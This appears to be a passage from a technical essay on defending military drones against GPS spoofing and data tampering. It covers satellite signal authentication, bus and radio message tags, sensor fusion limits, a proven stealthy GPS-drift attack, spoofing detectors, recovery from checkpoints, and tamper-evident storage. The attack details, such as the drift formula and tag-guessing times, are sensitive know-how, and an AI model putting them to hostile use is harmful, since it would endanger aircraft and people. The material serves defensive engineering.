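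M-code still works despite the cancellation, because the older control system has provided its main functions since a 2020 upgrade. The Space Force is now extending that system and has awarded Lockheed Martin another $199 million since April. It hopes to have the upgrade ready for the 2028 launch of the first GPS IIIF satellite, a new type (The Vanguard USA's *SDA Tranche 1 launch targets Oct. 10 as GPS moves off OCX*). A longer contract to maintain and upgrade the ground system should follow in mid-2028, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract* (2026).

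Those dates matter because GPS IIIF satellites will be able to concentrate a stronger M-code signal on one region. Lockheed Martin, which builds them, claims eight times the resistance to jamming. If that means a receiver can withstand eight times as much jamming power, a jammer that now blocks reception within 50 kilometres would block it only within about 18, because signal power falls with the square of the distance.

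### Which drones go without

The Gray Eagle, which is about as large as a light aircraft, is the only US Army drone that will receive M-code. An Army spokesperson told Breaking Defense that small drones need "other solutions" because of limits on size, weight and power. A smaller, low-power receiver is still in development.

A military GPS receiver would be hard to justify on a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and flies once. Foreign drone makers also need American approval to buy one. Strout (2021) reported in *BAE Systems to deliver first M-Code GPS User Equipment to Germany* that Germany was the first foreign country to obtain M-code receivers and that other agreements were then in preparation. Manufacturers in countries without such an agreement can't simply order the receivers. Cheap attack drones and most drones built outside the United States and its close allies therefore depend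 on civilian signals or on navigation without satellites.

Galileo has an important advantage for these drones because OSNMA is free and many receivers need only a software update to use it. Companies already sell compatible receivers for ships, farms and lorries, and one chip maker has built OSNMA into a chip for small devices.

| Signal | What it authenticates | Who can use it | Status in late 2026 |
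|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian GPS | Nothing | Anyone | In service |
| Galileo OSNMA | Orbit and clock data | Anyone | In service since July 2025 |
| Galileo SAS | The distance measurement, every 30 seconds | Anyone with a suitable receiver and the downloaded files | Tests under way, general use planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| GPS M-code | The data and the distance measurement | US forces and approved allies | Partly fielded |

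### Wires without authentication

An authenticated satellite position can still be altered on its way to the autopilot. Sensors and computers inside an aircraft exchange messages over shared wires called data buses. Engineers designed the common types when they trusted everything on the wire.

Many military aircraft use a bus called MIL-STD-1553, which dates from the 1970s. One computer controls the traffic and addresses up to 31 devices by number. A check bit on each word detects some electrical errors, but nothing proves which device sent it. Drones often use CAN, a bus from the car industry. A CAN message begins with a label for its contents, such as "motor speed", and any device on the wire can send any label. CAN's checksum detects noise, but an attacker can compute a correct checksum for a false message. A supplier's satellite module could send commands to Plover's motors if its firmware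 had been altered.

Drone makers could copy the way carmakers authenticate messages sent over a wire. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and both count the messages. The sender computes a tag from the key, the message and the count, and the receiver rejects any message whose count is not new. A standard CAN message holds only 8 bytes of data, so one common format shortens the tag to 24 bits and sends only the last 8 bits of the count, which together take up half of that space.

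The receiver works out the full count from those 8 bits. Suppose it last accepted message 3,000, whose last 8 bits represent 184 (the remainder when 3,000 is divided by 256). If the next message carries 185, the receiver infers that it is number 3,001. But 8 bits can represent only 256 values, so if a fault makes the receiver miss 300 messages, it infers the wrong count, computes a tag that doesn't match and rejects genuine messages until the two ends synchronise again. The count must also survive a restart, because a device that begins again from zero would accept recordings of old messages.

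A 24-bit tag would be too short if an attacker could keep guessing. The table assumes that the receiver never reacts to wrong guesses.

| Channel | Tag length | Guesses | Average time to one accepted forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN with a shortened tag | 24 bits | 1,000 a second | 4.7 hours |
| Galileo message | 40 bits | One every 30 seconds | About 1 million years |
| MAVLink 2 command | 48 bits | 1,000 a second | About 8,900 years |

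The short tag is acceptable on a bus if the receiver raises an alarm or changes keys after a few dozen failed checks. Otherwise, an attacker could get one false motor command accepted in an afternoon by guessing tags.

The extra bytes for a tag and a count also slow the bus. Four motor speeds of 14 bits each take 7 bytes and fit into one CAN message, but with a tag and a count they need two. A newer version of CAN carries up to 64 bytes per message, so the extra bytes slow it much less. Computing a tag typically takes a small processor tens of microseconds. This is much shorter than the 2.5 milliseconds between motor commands sent 400 times a second, but the delays add up if every sensor message needs a tag.

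The cheapest sensors can't compute authentication tags. A tag would probably have stopped the false setting that Erba and colleagues planted in a motion sensor by radio, but it can't recover the message that the interference destroyed. The drone is left with missing data instead of false data, and missing data crashed the simulated drones in the same study. Authenticating such a connection is useful only if the drone has another source of data to fall back on.

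### The price of a signed command

Radio commands have more room for tags. MAVLink 2 adds 13 bytes to a signed message: 1 for the link number, 6 for the time stamp and 6 for the tag. This lengthens the regular "heartbeat", a short message that shows a device is still connected, by 62 per cent, from 21 bytes to 34, and the largest message by 5 per cent, from 267 bytes to 280.

On a slow radio link that carries 5,760 bytes a second, signing 100 messages a second would use 1,300 bytes a second, nearly a quarter of the capacity. The crew could make room by sending fewer status reports. Leaving the less important messages unsigned would also save space, but the receiver would then need a rule for which unsigned messages to accept.

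Plover may have to accept some unauthenticated messages even if its ground station signs every command. MAVLink's rules allow a device to accept unsigned status reports from radios that can't sign them. Position reports from other aircraft arrive through ADS-B, which has no authentication, so a false report of an aircraft may make Plover turn back.

Signing also does not hide a message, so an enemy who receives a signed mission upload can read the waypoints unless the radio encrypts them. And if a crew in the field replaces a ground station in a hurry and forgets to load the key, Plover will reject its real operator's commands as it would an impostor's. Crews who have experienced this may be tempted to leave signing off.

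### Sensors that send random challenges

A sensor that emits its own energy, such as a radar or a lidar, can test an echo by varying what it sends and checking whether the echo varies in the same way. This avoids the need for a secret key, which a reflecting object such as a truck can't add to the echo. PyCRA, a method proposed by Yasser Shoukry and colleagues in 2015, switches off the sensor's transmitter at random moments. A real echo then disappears, so any signal that continues must come from somewhere else.

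Suppose Plover's radar altimeter, which measures height, works in 100 slots a second and stays silent in a random half of them. A spoofer who transmits all the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of going unnoticed for ten slots, because none of the ten can be silent. But the altimeter loses half its measurements. If it is silent in only one slot in ten, it keeps 90 per cent of them but needs about 66 slots to detect the spoofer with the same certainty, which takes two-thirds of a second instead of a tenth.

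A fast enough spoofer can evade detection when the sensor goes silent. Hocheol Shin and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a digital sensor examines its input only at intervals, so a spoofer that notices the silence quickly can stop transmitting before the next sample. Designers can make the sensor sample more often, but attackers can respond by building faster equipment.

Random timing has the same limit against a radar deception transmitter, because it sends back delayed copies of the radar's own signal, including every random change. Random challenges work well against recordings and signals prepared in advance, but much less well against equipment that receives a challenge and responds at once. Ordinary cameras can't use random challenges because they emit no signal.

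### When the enemy captures a key

If 50 drones share a command key, all of them are at risk as soon as one crashes in enemy territory. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage.

The ground station doesn't even have to store all 50 keys, because it can compute each one from a master key that never leaves the base:

drone key = hash(master key + drone number)

Plover carries only the key produced by the hash, not the master key. Someone who extracts Plover's key can't reverse the hash to recover the master key, just as a forger can't reverse Galileo's chain. They can still impersonate Plover to the ground station and send false reports with valid tags until the crew notices the loss and cancels its key. The master key is now the more valuable target, because capturing the ground station that holds it would expose every drone.

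Cancelling a key is simple at the base but harder when drones communicate directly with one another, because each must receive a message that Plover's key is no longer valid, and an enemy can jam that message. Keys that expire automatically avoid this problem. A two-hour key would cover Plover's 67-minute flight and be useless by evening. Expiry needs a reliable clock, however, and a drone delayed by strong winds could lose contact with its own crew if its key expired in flight.

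A protected chip can make a key difficult to copy, but a captor may still be able to use the key by leaving the chip in the drone and feeding it messages. Fault injection can also defeat the protection on some chips. Designers should therefore assume that an enemy who captures a drone will eventually be able to use its key.

An M-code receiver needs secret keys, so an army has to plan for losing the receiver. An OSNMA receiver holds only public keys, and the European GNSS Service Centre notes that SAS users won't have to store confidential keys either. For a drone that may not come back, carrying no secret keys could matter more than the better protection M-code offers.

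### A true report of a false truck

Suppose Plover's receiver authenticates Galileo's messages, its camera tags its pictures, its bus rejects false devices and its radio link rejects false commands. A plywood truck stands at the river crossing. The camera photographs it, and the recognition model labels it "truck". The mistaken report reaches headquarters with a valid tag and the correct position because nobody has altered the data.

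A radar that sends random challenges would make the same mistake if the enemy had fixed metal reflectors to the plywood. The reflectors are real objects, so their echo stops when the radar stops transmitting, as it should. Authentication can show which sensor made an observation and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the object is a truck. To establish that, Plover needs a second observation that the decoy's builders did not prepare for, such as engine heat or tracks in the mud.

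## Checking sensors against each other and restoring a sound estimate

A false reading is easier to catch when a second sensor measures the same thing by different means. A transmitter that imitates navigation satellites does not affect a camera, so an enemy who wants the satellite receiver and the camera to give the same false position has to mount two attacks and make them agree.

### Five position sources

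Suppose Plover has five sources of position, and each reports how many metres the drone is east of its planned route. The readings are 10, 10.2, 9.9, 60 and 61, and the last two are false. The mean is 30.2, so software that averages the readings would overcorrect and steer the drone about 20 metres west of the route. The median is 10.2, and it would stay there even if the two false sources reported 6,000 metres.

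If the enemy corrupts a third source, the readings might be 10, 10.2, 60, 60.5 and 61. The mean is then 40.3 and the median is 60. Software can't tell from these readings alone that the larger group is false, and if it discards outliers, it will throw away the two true readings.

### The limit on corrupted sensors

*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the general limit on how many corrupted sensors can be tolerated when a system changes over time and its sensors measure different things. Software can recover the true state despite q corrupted sensors only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

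Suppose only four sensors can distinguish "10 metres east" from "60 metres east", and the enemy may control two of them. If two report 10 and two report 60, either pair could be false, and no calculation can choose between them. A fifth sensor breaks the tie. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) state in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that if the enemy may control q sensors, the remaining sensors must still determine the state after any 2q are removed. Recovery is impossible once half or more are under attack.

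Counting the sensors on board can be misleading. Plover might have five: a satellite receiver, a camera that matches the ground to a map, motion sensors, a barometer and a compass. But a shift of 50 metres to the east would change the position reported by only the receiver and the camera. Correcting one corrupted sensor requires more than two that respond to the shift, so the software can notice that the receiver and the camera disagree but can't tell which is wrong. A third source of horizontal position, such as a radio beacon at a known place, would let it identify the corrupted one.

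Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all systems of the kind they studied can tolerate attacks on just under half of their sensors, which is the maximum. "Almost all" means that if the numbers describing a system were drawn at random, the probability of getting an exception would be zero. A drone can easily be an exception because its numbers are not random. For example, its barometer does not respond to eastward movement.

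Collecting more successive sets of readings can let the software correct for more attacked sensors, but only until the number of sets equals the number of quantities in the state. With 20 quantities and ten sets a second, the software reaches that limit in two seconds.

The proof assumes a linear system with a known model and no noise, and an enemy who attacks the same sensors throughout. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) likewise limits the exact result to the noiseless case. With noise, an attacker can hide a small error in the ordinary scatter of the readings. The assumption that the targets stay fixed suits malicious software inside a sensor better than a radio operator who can switch targets mid-flight. The theory otherwise allows for a strong attacker, who can produce false readings of any size or pattern. It also counts an attack on the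 link between a sensor and the computer as an attack on the sensor.

Finding how many corrupted sensors a design can tolerate may require testing every combination of sensors, of which there are 1,024 for ten sensors and more than a billion for 30. The ideal recovery method looks for the smallest group of false sensors that would explain all the readings, and it has the same difficulty. Fawzi and colleagues propose a quicker substitute that minimises the total size of the disagreements between the readings and the estimate. With five equal position sources, this gives the median. In other systems it may correct fewer errors than the ideal method.

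### Why one antenna may count as one source

The limit is useful only if the designer counts the sources correctly. A receiver that uses GPS, Galileo and GLONASS can calculate three positions, but all three sets of signals arrive through one antenna. An enemy who can overpower one set may be able to send false versions of the others from the same place.

Suppose Plover's five sources are those three satellite systems, the map-matching camera and a radio beacon. If one spoofer falsifies all three satellite readings, the median of the five is false too. If the software first merges the satellite positions into a single reading, it has three independent sources and can correct for one false reading.

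Extra satellite systems still make an attack harder, as the DJI Phantom 4 experiment showed. A Galileo position based on authenticated messages is also harder to fake than a civilian GPS position, so a disagreement between the two is a reason to suspect GPS.

A receiver with several antennas can detect a spoofer by measuring where signals come from. Genuine satellites are spread across the sky, while signals from a single transmitter all arrive from one direction. Wan, Kim and colleagues (2019) note in *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment* that such methods need hardware changes and assume the spoofer has one antenna. They cite earlier research that found a spoofer with several antennas can escape detection.

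Other parts that sensors share need the same attention. If two cameras use the same stored map and an intruder edits it, the estimates from both will be wrong. PX4 uses satellite height to estimate the barometer's error, so the barometer is not a fully independent check on satellite height.

### A drift that no detector can find

Even a perfect detector is limited by the information its sensors supply. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khazraei, Meng and Pajic, 2024) proves that one common set of sensors supplies too little to rule out an attack. The drone's only sensors are a satellite receiver, which measures position, and motion sensors, which measure orientation and rotation. The attacker changes only the position the receiver reports, and doesn't need to know how the drone's filter or controller works.

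The attack subtracts a steadily growing distance from the true position:

reported position = true position − C × t

Here C is a speed that the attacker chooses and t is the time since the attack began. The drone appears to fall behind, so its controller makes it fly faster by C. From then on, the extra movement and the subtracted distance cancel out, and the reported path looks like a normal flight. The motion sensors do not contradict it, because a drone tilts and turns in the same way at one steady speed as at another. (Air resistance would make a slight difference, but a small change in the wind would have the same effect.)

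The start of the attack leaves a trace, because the drone has to change speed. The proof therefore requires the drone and its controller together to be incrementally exponentially stable. This means that if two copies of the drone start in different states and meet the same gusts and commands, the difference between them shrinks exponentially. Designers want this property because it makes a drone recover quickly from disturbances, but it also makes the trace of the attack fade quickly.

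Khazraei and colleagues measure stealth by a detector's advantage, the probability of an alarm during an attack minus the probability of a false alarm. A detector that guesses at random has an advantage of zero. They prove that no detector's advantage can exceed a limit set by C, however long the attack lasts, even though the position error grows without bound. For slow drifts, the limit is roughly proportional to C. This result requires restoring a minus sign missing from the paper's final formula. Halving the drift speed roughly halves the limit and doubles the time needed to reach a given error.

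They also simulated a drone flying around a square with sides of about 100 metres. With C at 0.05, which is 5 centimetres per second if the units are metric, the drone finished 10 metres from its intended endpoint. In 5,000 runs, two standard detectors raised alarms about as often with the attack as without it. If Plover's position error grew at the same rate, it would be about 100 metres off after its 33-minute flight to the crossing.

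Malicious software between a drone's receiver and its autopilot can subtract an offset from the true position without knowing that position. To do the same, a radio spoofer would have to track the drone, as in the PX4 study of slow drift.

### Which sensor would expose it?

Khazraei and colleagues do not name a sensor that would defeat the attack, but their proof indicates that the drone needs a reading of its position or ground speed that the attacker doesn't control, because the true and reported flights differ in both. A second inertial unit or a compass would not help. A barometer would reveal a false height but not a sideways drift.

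A camera can measure position by matching the ground to a map. If its typical error is 10 metres and the alarm sounds at three times that, a drift of 5 centimetres per second would trigger the alarm after ten minutes. The drift could add up to 30 metres of error but could not keep growing undetected.

A camera that measures only speed over the ground gives weaker protection. If an error in the estimated height makes its speed measurement wrong by 1 per cent, the error at 20 metres per second is 0.2 metres per second. This is four times the attacker's drift, so the software could not distinguish the attack from the camera's own error.

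This result agrees with the limit that Fawzi and colleagues found. The drone that Khazraei and colleagues studied has only one sensor that can distinguish two positions, and correcting one corrupted sensor requires three such sensors. With a trustworthy map camera, the drone has two, which is enough to raise an alarm but not enough to tell from the readings alone which sensor is wrong.

### Learned detectors

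Other researchers have trained neural networks to recognise spoofing. *Learning-based Detection of GPS Spoofing Attack for Quadrotors* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called QUADFormer, which examines the sequence of innovations from the Kalman filter that combines the sensor data. It uses a transformer, a type of network that compares every point in a sequence with the others, to look for patterns that a fixed threshold would miss. The researchers argue that thresholds work poorly on drones because fast turns and irregular noise keep changing what a normal innovation looks like.

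Eight tests compared QUADFormer with six other methods, one for each combination of two drone models, two kinds of noise and two kinds of attack. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of attacked moments that raised an alarm. The table gives the range of each over the eight tests, in per cent, for QUADFormer and four of the other methods.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
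|---|---|---|
| QUADFormer | 89–92 | 93–97 |
| Convolutional neural network | 85–96 | 67–84 |
| Recurrent neural network | 78–90 | 74–86 |
| Support vector machine, a simpler learned classifier | 75–94 | 61–82 |
| CUSUM, a running total of unusual innovations | 69–75 | 58–76 |

QUADFormer missed far fewer attacked moments than the rival methods, although some of them had higher precision in some tests. The team built its own versions of these methods, so a specialist might have tuned them better. The test noise follows exact mathematical formulas, which suggests that the results come from simulation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) say in *QUADFormer*, a longer account of the same detector, that they also carried out real, low-cost electronic attacks on drones.

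A detector with high precision in a test can still raise many false alarms on an ordinary flight, because precision depends on how much of the test the attack covers. If recall is 95 per cent, precision is 90 per cent and the attack covers a tenth of the test, the detector raises a false alarm on about 1.2 per cent of normal readings, or about seven a minute at ten readings a second. If the attack covers half the test, the same scores imply a false alarm on about 11 per cent of normal readings. The 2025 paper gives no false-alarm rate, which an operator would need because most flights involve no attack and every alarm on them is false.

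The paper also reports no test against an attacker who adapted to the detector. Kim and colleagues showed that a second network can learn to keep innovations small while pushing a drone off course, and somebody could train one against QUADFormer. The theorem about undetectable drift covers learned detectors too, but only on drones with the limited sensors it assumes. QUADFormer's drone also has a stereo camera, which measures its movement independently of the satellites. This should make very slow attacks harder, though the camera's estimate drifts during a long flight.

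To expose a replay attack, in which the enemy feeds the computer old but genuine sensor readings, the controller can add small random movements to the flight and check that they appear in the readings. A recording made earlier will not contain them. *Towards Resilient UAV* (Yoon, Wan and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method of this kind, which raises the detection rate but makes control less efficient. This kind of test would not expose the steady drift described above, because that attacker starts from the drone's true position, which includes every random movement.

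### Restoring a state from before the attack

The usual response to an alarm is to stop using the suspect sensor. That prevents new errors but leaves the old ones in memory, including a false position, a false speed and any wrong correction that the filter has learned for another sensor. To remove them, the software can return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state:

1. During normal flight, it saves the state every few seconds and keeps the sensor readings that follow.
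2. After an alarm, it works out which sensor is false.
3. It loads a checkpoint from before the attack began.
4. It runs the filter forward to the present through the stored readings, leaving out those from the false sensor.

The readings need little storage. Six motion-sensor values of 4 bytes each, recorded 250 times a second, take about 360 kilobytes a minute.

The difficult part is step 3. Suppose a spoofer starts to shift Plover's estimate by 1 metre per second at 100 seconds into the flight, and the alarm comes at 125 seconds, when the error is 25 metres. A checkpoint from 90 seconds is sound. The software replays 35 seconds of motion-sensor data from there, and the result contains only the error of those sensors. If an accelerometer has a small constant error a, the position error after t seconds is

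position error = ½ × a × t²

If a is 0.01 metres per second squared, 35 seconds of replay adds about 6 metres of error, which is clearly better than the 25 metres in the estimate being replaced. A checkpoint taken at 110 seconds is already 10 metres wrong. If the filter has also absorbed the false speed of 1 metre per second, the remaining 15 seconds of replay add another 15 metres, and the restored estimate is no better than the one it replaces.

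An older checkpoint is more likely to be sound, but it needs a longer replay. The table shows how quickly the error caused by the accelerometer alone grows. Real drones also start with errors in speed and direction, though a filter can estimate and remove part of the accelerometer's error beforehand.

| Time without a position from outside | Accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² | Accelerometer error of 0.001 m/s² |
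|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5 m | 0.05 m |
| 1 minute | 18 m | 1.8 m |
| 10 minutes | 1,800 m | 180 m |
| 33 minutes | 20 km | 2 km |

Going back to a checkpoint after a very slow attack can increase the position error. A drift of 5 centimetres per second, unnoticed for ten minutes, causes an error of 30 metres. Replaying ten minutes of motion data would replace it with an error of 180 or 1,800 metres. Checkpoints therefore suit fast attacks that are soon detected, while slow attacks require a map match or another outside position to correct the drone's estimate directly.

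### Recovery experiments

In *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a drone discards too much sensor data. They used an existing recovery method that, after an alarm, ignores every sensor in case all are compromised and steers by stored states. They attacked the satellite receiver and the accelerometer, two of the five kinds of sensor on a Pixhawk drone.

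The first attack came during take-off, when the drone was supposed to climb to 10 metres. Without working sensors, the recovery method calculated that the drone was still too low and sent it up to 18 metres. The drone returned to its course, but the mission took 15 seconds longer. The second attack came during landing. The drone took about 20 seconds longer to descend and landed 15 metres from its destination, compared with a usual satellite positioning error of about 5 metres.

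The team's own system, DeLorean, also compares the errors in all the physical quantities that the drone estimates to work out which sensors probably caused them. It removes only those sensors, reconstructs the missing quantities from stored history, and keeps using live readings from the rest. When several sensors were under attack, it identified 96 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others.

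DeLorean recovered the vehicle in 93 per cent of attacks on several sensors. Vehicles strayed less than half as far from their routes as with the worst-case method, and delays were 2.5 times shorter. The diagnosis works independently of the alarm, so it could also dismiss false alarms. It cut needless recoveries to a quarter of the number seen with three simpler diagnosis methods. The tests covered four real and two simulated vehicles, and none of the real ones crashed.

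This is the best evidence that recovery in flight can work, but the researchers assumed that every journey began in a place free of attack and had no obstacles in its path. The 93 per cent success rate also covers real and simulated vehicles together, not real drones alone.

They also report that every mission under a stealthy attack succeeded. To keep corrupted data out of the history, they calculate the longest time such an attack could go undetected and use only data older than that. This works if there is such a limit. But for a drone with only satellite and motion sensors, the theorem of Khazraei and colleagues implies that an attack can stay hidden indefinitely, so no checkpoint made after take-off is certain to be sound.

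### How long a drone can fly without satellites

Once the drone stops using its satellite receiver, its estimate of its position becomes less certain every second. Yoon and colleagues define the escape time as how long the error will stay within a chosen limit with a chosen probability. They proved that with motion sensors alone, the uncertainty grows without bound. The same is true of any sensor that measures only changes in position, and Wan and colleagues give the example of a camera that measures speed. A better sensor of this kind lengthens the escape time but can't make it unlimited.

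The software can calculate the escape time as soon as an attack begins, because the growth in uncertainty depends on the sensors' known noise, not on future readings. In the simulation by Yoon and colleagues, a false signal shifted the reported position by 100 units along both axes. Without a detector, the drone flew to −90, −90 while estimating that it had reached its target of 10, 10. With the detector, the drone stopped using the satellite data, and the software calculated with 99 per cent confidence that the error would stay below 2 units for 2.9 seconds. That figure depends on the noise chosen for the simulation, so it is a poor guide to how real drones would perform.

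A drone can use this time to land somewhere safe or to leave the spoofer's range. Wan and colleagues simulated the second option. Their drone measures the strength of the false signal at several points along its path and estimates the transmitter's position from how strength falls with distance. It then plans a route that should take it out of range before the escape time ends. With an error limit of 3 units, it had 12.5 seconds to escape and got out in time. When the attack began close to the transmitter, it got out 1.1 seconds late.

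This is only practical against a short-range transmitter. A strong one on the ground can reach a low-flying drone from about 40 kilometres away. Plover would need 33 minutes to cover that distance, and by then even the better accelerometer in the table would have put it 2 kilometres off. The simulation also had only one transmitter of constant power. Several working together would distort the estimate of where to flee from.

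Another weakness of both designs is that the drone resumes using satellite signals as soon as the detector's score falls below the alarm threshold, without the longer wait that Oktenli recommends before a weapon regains permission to act. The score also allows for the drone's growing uncertainty, so a persistent false position may eventually pass, as it does when an ordinary filter's gate widens.

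## Storage and start-up checks that reveal tampering

A drone can restore its position estimate from a checkpoint only if nobody has altered the checkpoint. The same is true of everything else it stores, including its mission, maps, model weights and flight log. Tamper-evident storage makes such changes detectable but may not prevent them. Most designs use hashes, which are short fingerprints of files.

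### A log that exposes edits

Suppose Plover passes the river crossing three times and logs 3, 5 and then 2 trucks. With each entry it stores a hash that also covers the previous hash:

new hash = hash(entry + previous hash)

A toy hash chain adds each entry to the previous hash, squares the sum and keeps the last two digits. For the entries 3, 5 and 2, the first hash is 3² = 9, or 09, because there is no earlier hash to add. The second is (5 + 9)² = 196, or 96, and the third is (2 + 96)² = 9,604, or 04.

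| Entry | Trucks logged | Stored hash | Hash if the 5 becomes a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 09 | 09 |
| 2 | 5 | 96 | 69 |
| 3 | 2 | 04 | 41 |

If an intruder changes the 5 to a 4, the stored hash is still 96, but the rule now gives 69. If the intruder corrects it to 69, the third entry's hash no longer matches. The intruder can recompute that hash too, and the log is then consistent, but it ends in 41 instead of 04. Deleting the third entry is even easier, because the other two still match their hashes.

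Both tricks fail if somebody outside the drone has the latest hash and the number of entries. Engineers call this outside copy an anchor. If Plover radioed "entry 3, hash 04" to the ground station, the intruder could remove only later entries without being detected. Under jamming, though, the last anchor may be half an hour old.

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a partial remedy in 1999. The logger tags each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with its own hash and erases the old one. Someone who seizes the drone at 10:00 finds only the current key and can't work out the earlier keys needed to forge earlier entries. The captor can still delete the log's last entries, but can't write a false landing entry in their place, because the key for that position no longer exists. A missing landing entry is therefore a warning, although a drone that crashed wouldn't have one either.

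A log like this could have helped after the drone incidents in the Baltic states, because other governments could reasonably doubt the data on an ordinary memory card that one side had held for weeks.

### Checking one block of a large card

Plover's card holds 4 GiB of maps, pictures and model weights. At 100 megabytes a second, hashing all of it takes about 43 seconds, which is too long to repeat each time the drone reads one picture. A hash tree lets the software check a single block. With four blocks, A to D, the tree looks like this:

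root = hash(hash(hA + hB) + hash(hC + hD))

Here hA is the hash of block A, and the plus signs again mean joining end to end. To check block C, Plover hashes it, joins the result to the stored hash of D and hashes the pair. It then joins this new hash to the stored hash of the A–B pair and hashes again. The result must equal the root. The check needs two stored hashes, and each doubling of the number of blocks adds one more.

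The card has 1,048,576 (2^20) blocks of 4 KiB, so checking one block takes 20 stored hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The whole tree fills about 64 MiB, or 1.6 per cent of the card. dm-verity, a Linux component for read-only storage, packs 128 hashes into each 4 KiB block, so its tree for this card would have only three levels. Android phones use dm-verity to check their system software.

Hash trees suit maps and weights better than fast-changing data, because every change to a block also changes all the hashes above it. The root hash needs separate protection, since an intruder who can rewrite the card can also build a new tree to match the altered data. The crew can sign the root hash or store it in a protected chip.

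### Old data with a valid root

A rollback attack replaces current data with an older copy that was once valid. Suppose Monday's mission takes Plover over a northern ridge. That night the staff learn of an air-defence unit there, and on Tuesday they load a route around it. An intruder who copied the card on Monday then restores the whole copy. Every block matches Monday's tree, and Monday's root has a genuine signature, so the drone accepts the old route.

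A counter that can only go up prevents an attacker from passing off an old, validly signed copy of the drone's data as current. The crew's computer signs the root hash together with a number, such as 17 on Monday and 18 on Tuesday, and a protected chip in the drone stores the highest number so far. Once the chip holds 18, the drone rejects Monday's copy because it is marked 17.

If the power fails after the drone has raised its counter but before it has finished saving a new mission, it will reject the old mission and have no complete new one. A safer procedure saves the new data first, then raises the counter, and only then deletes the old copy. After an interruption, the drone can accept signed data numbered one above the counter and finish the update.

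Counters in flash memory also wear out. One that lasted for 100,000 increments would survive decades if updated once per daily mission, but only 28 hours if updated every second. Counters can also hinder the crew when new firmware turns out to be faulty, because they block a return to the old version until the manufacturer re-signs it with a higher number.

### From the first program to the base station

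Checks on stored data are useless if an attacker has replaced the program that runs them. Designers therefore make the processor start with a small program that the chip maker built into it and that nobody can rewrite. This program checks the signature on the next program before running it, the next program does the same for the one after, and so on up to the autopilot. If any signature is wrong, the start-up stops.

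Many computers also record what they load. Before each program starts, the one before it sends its hash, called a measurement, to a security chip. The chip combines it with the value in one of its registers:

register = hash(register + measurement)

Software can add measurements to the register but can't set it to a chosen value until the computer restarts. A malicious program can't erase its own measurement, because the previous program recorded it in the register before handing over control.

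Attestation reports this record to someone else:

1. The base station sends the drone a random number.
2. The security chip signs the register and the random number with a private key that never leaves it.
3. The base station checks the signature and the number, then compares the register with the value it expects for that software.

The random number stops an enemy from replaying last week's report. The base station needs an up-to-date list of expected values, because every genuine update also changes the register. The report covers only what the drone loaded, so if an intruder exploits a flaw in a genuine program at 09:20, the register still has the same value as at 09:00.

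### When there is no link

Without a link, Plover can't send an attestation report, but the fixed first program still prevents altered software from running, the hash tree still reveals altered blocks, and the counter still reveals old ones. The security chip can also lock a key to the register, so altered software can't decrypt the missions and maps. The crew can collect a full report by cable before take-off and another after landing.

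The drone can't receive notice during the flight that the manufacturer has withdrawn a faulty program. It also has to respond to a failed check without outside help, and it can't stop in the air. A second signed copy of the current software gives it a backup.

If a multi-rotor drone restarts in flight, it falls about 44 metres in the first three seconds without its flight program, so it can't wait 43 seconds to hash the whole card. The software can check the small flight program immediately and use the hash tree to check the maps and pictures as it reads them.

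### Protecting working memory

Files leave the protected card when the computer copies them into working memory. On many small flight controllers, that memory is inside the processor chip, where a captor can't easily reach it. Plover's recognition computer and the servers at headquarters have separate memory chips, and anyone with access to the wires between memory and processor can try to read or change the data passing along them.

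Encryption hides data but doesn't necessarily reveal tampering. If an enemy changes encrypted data, the processor decrypts it into random values and may continue using them. An authentication tag beside each piece of data exposes the change, but an enemy who recorded an old piece with its tag can put both back undetected. Detecting this replay requires a tree of counters with its root inside the processor.

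| Protection | Enemy reads memory | Enemy writes new data | Enemy puts old data back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Sees scrambled data | May go unnoticed | Goes unnoticed |
| Encryption and tags | Sees scrambled data | Detected | Goes unnoticed |
| Encryption, tags and a counter tree | Sees scrambled data | Detected | Detected |

Intel's first version of SGX, which isolates part of a program from the rest of the computer, used such a tree. The Intel cryptographer Shay Gueron reported in 2016 that it slowed standard test programs by about 5.5 per cent on average. The protected area was at most 128 megabytes.

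Protecting a larger area of memory takes more storage and can require more fetches. Processors fetch memory in 64-byte lines, so a tree with eight branches at each step needs 8 levels to cover 512 megabytes and 12 to cover a terabyte, and the processor may have to fetch a hash or counter at each level. An 8-byte tag and an 8-byte counter for every line would add 256 gigabytes to that terabyte, not counting the tree's higher levels. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that protection against replayed data disappeared when the technology moved from personal computers to servers, where the aim was to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

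Intel's replacement for servers uses one spare bit of error-correcting memory to mark each line that the protected path wrote. If the processor finds a line there without the mark, it treats this as an attack and disables SGX, according to Intel's design paper, *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025, first released in 2021). The processor cannot tell from the mark how old a line is.

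*SecDDR* (2022) proposes authenticating the connection to the memory instead of building a tree. A chip on each memory module would hold a private key from its manufacturer, prove its identity to the processor, and agree with it on a shared key and counter. A lost or repeated message should then make the two counters differ. The design would need new memory modules, so it can't help existing servers.

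### Devices on the memory bus

Three attacks in 2025 showed how much the missing protection matters. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket. They targeted SGX, Intel's newer TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines (simulated computers on a shared server), even from the people who run the server.

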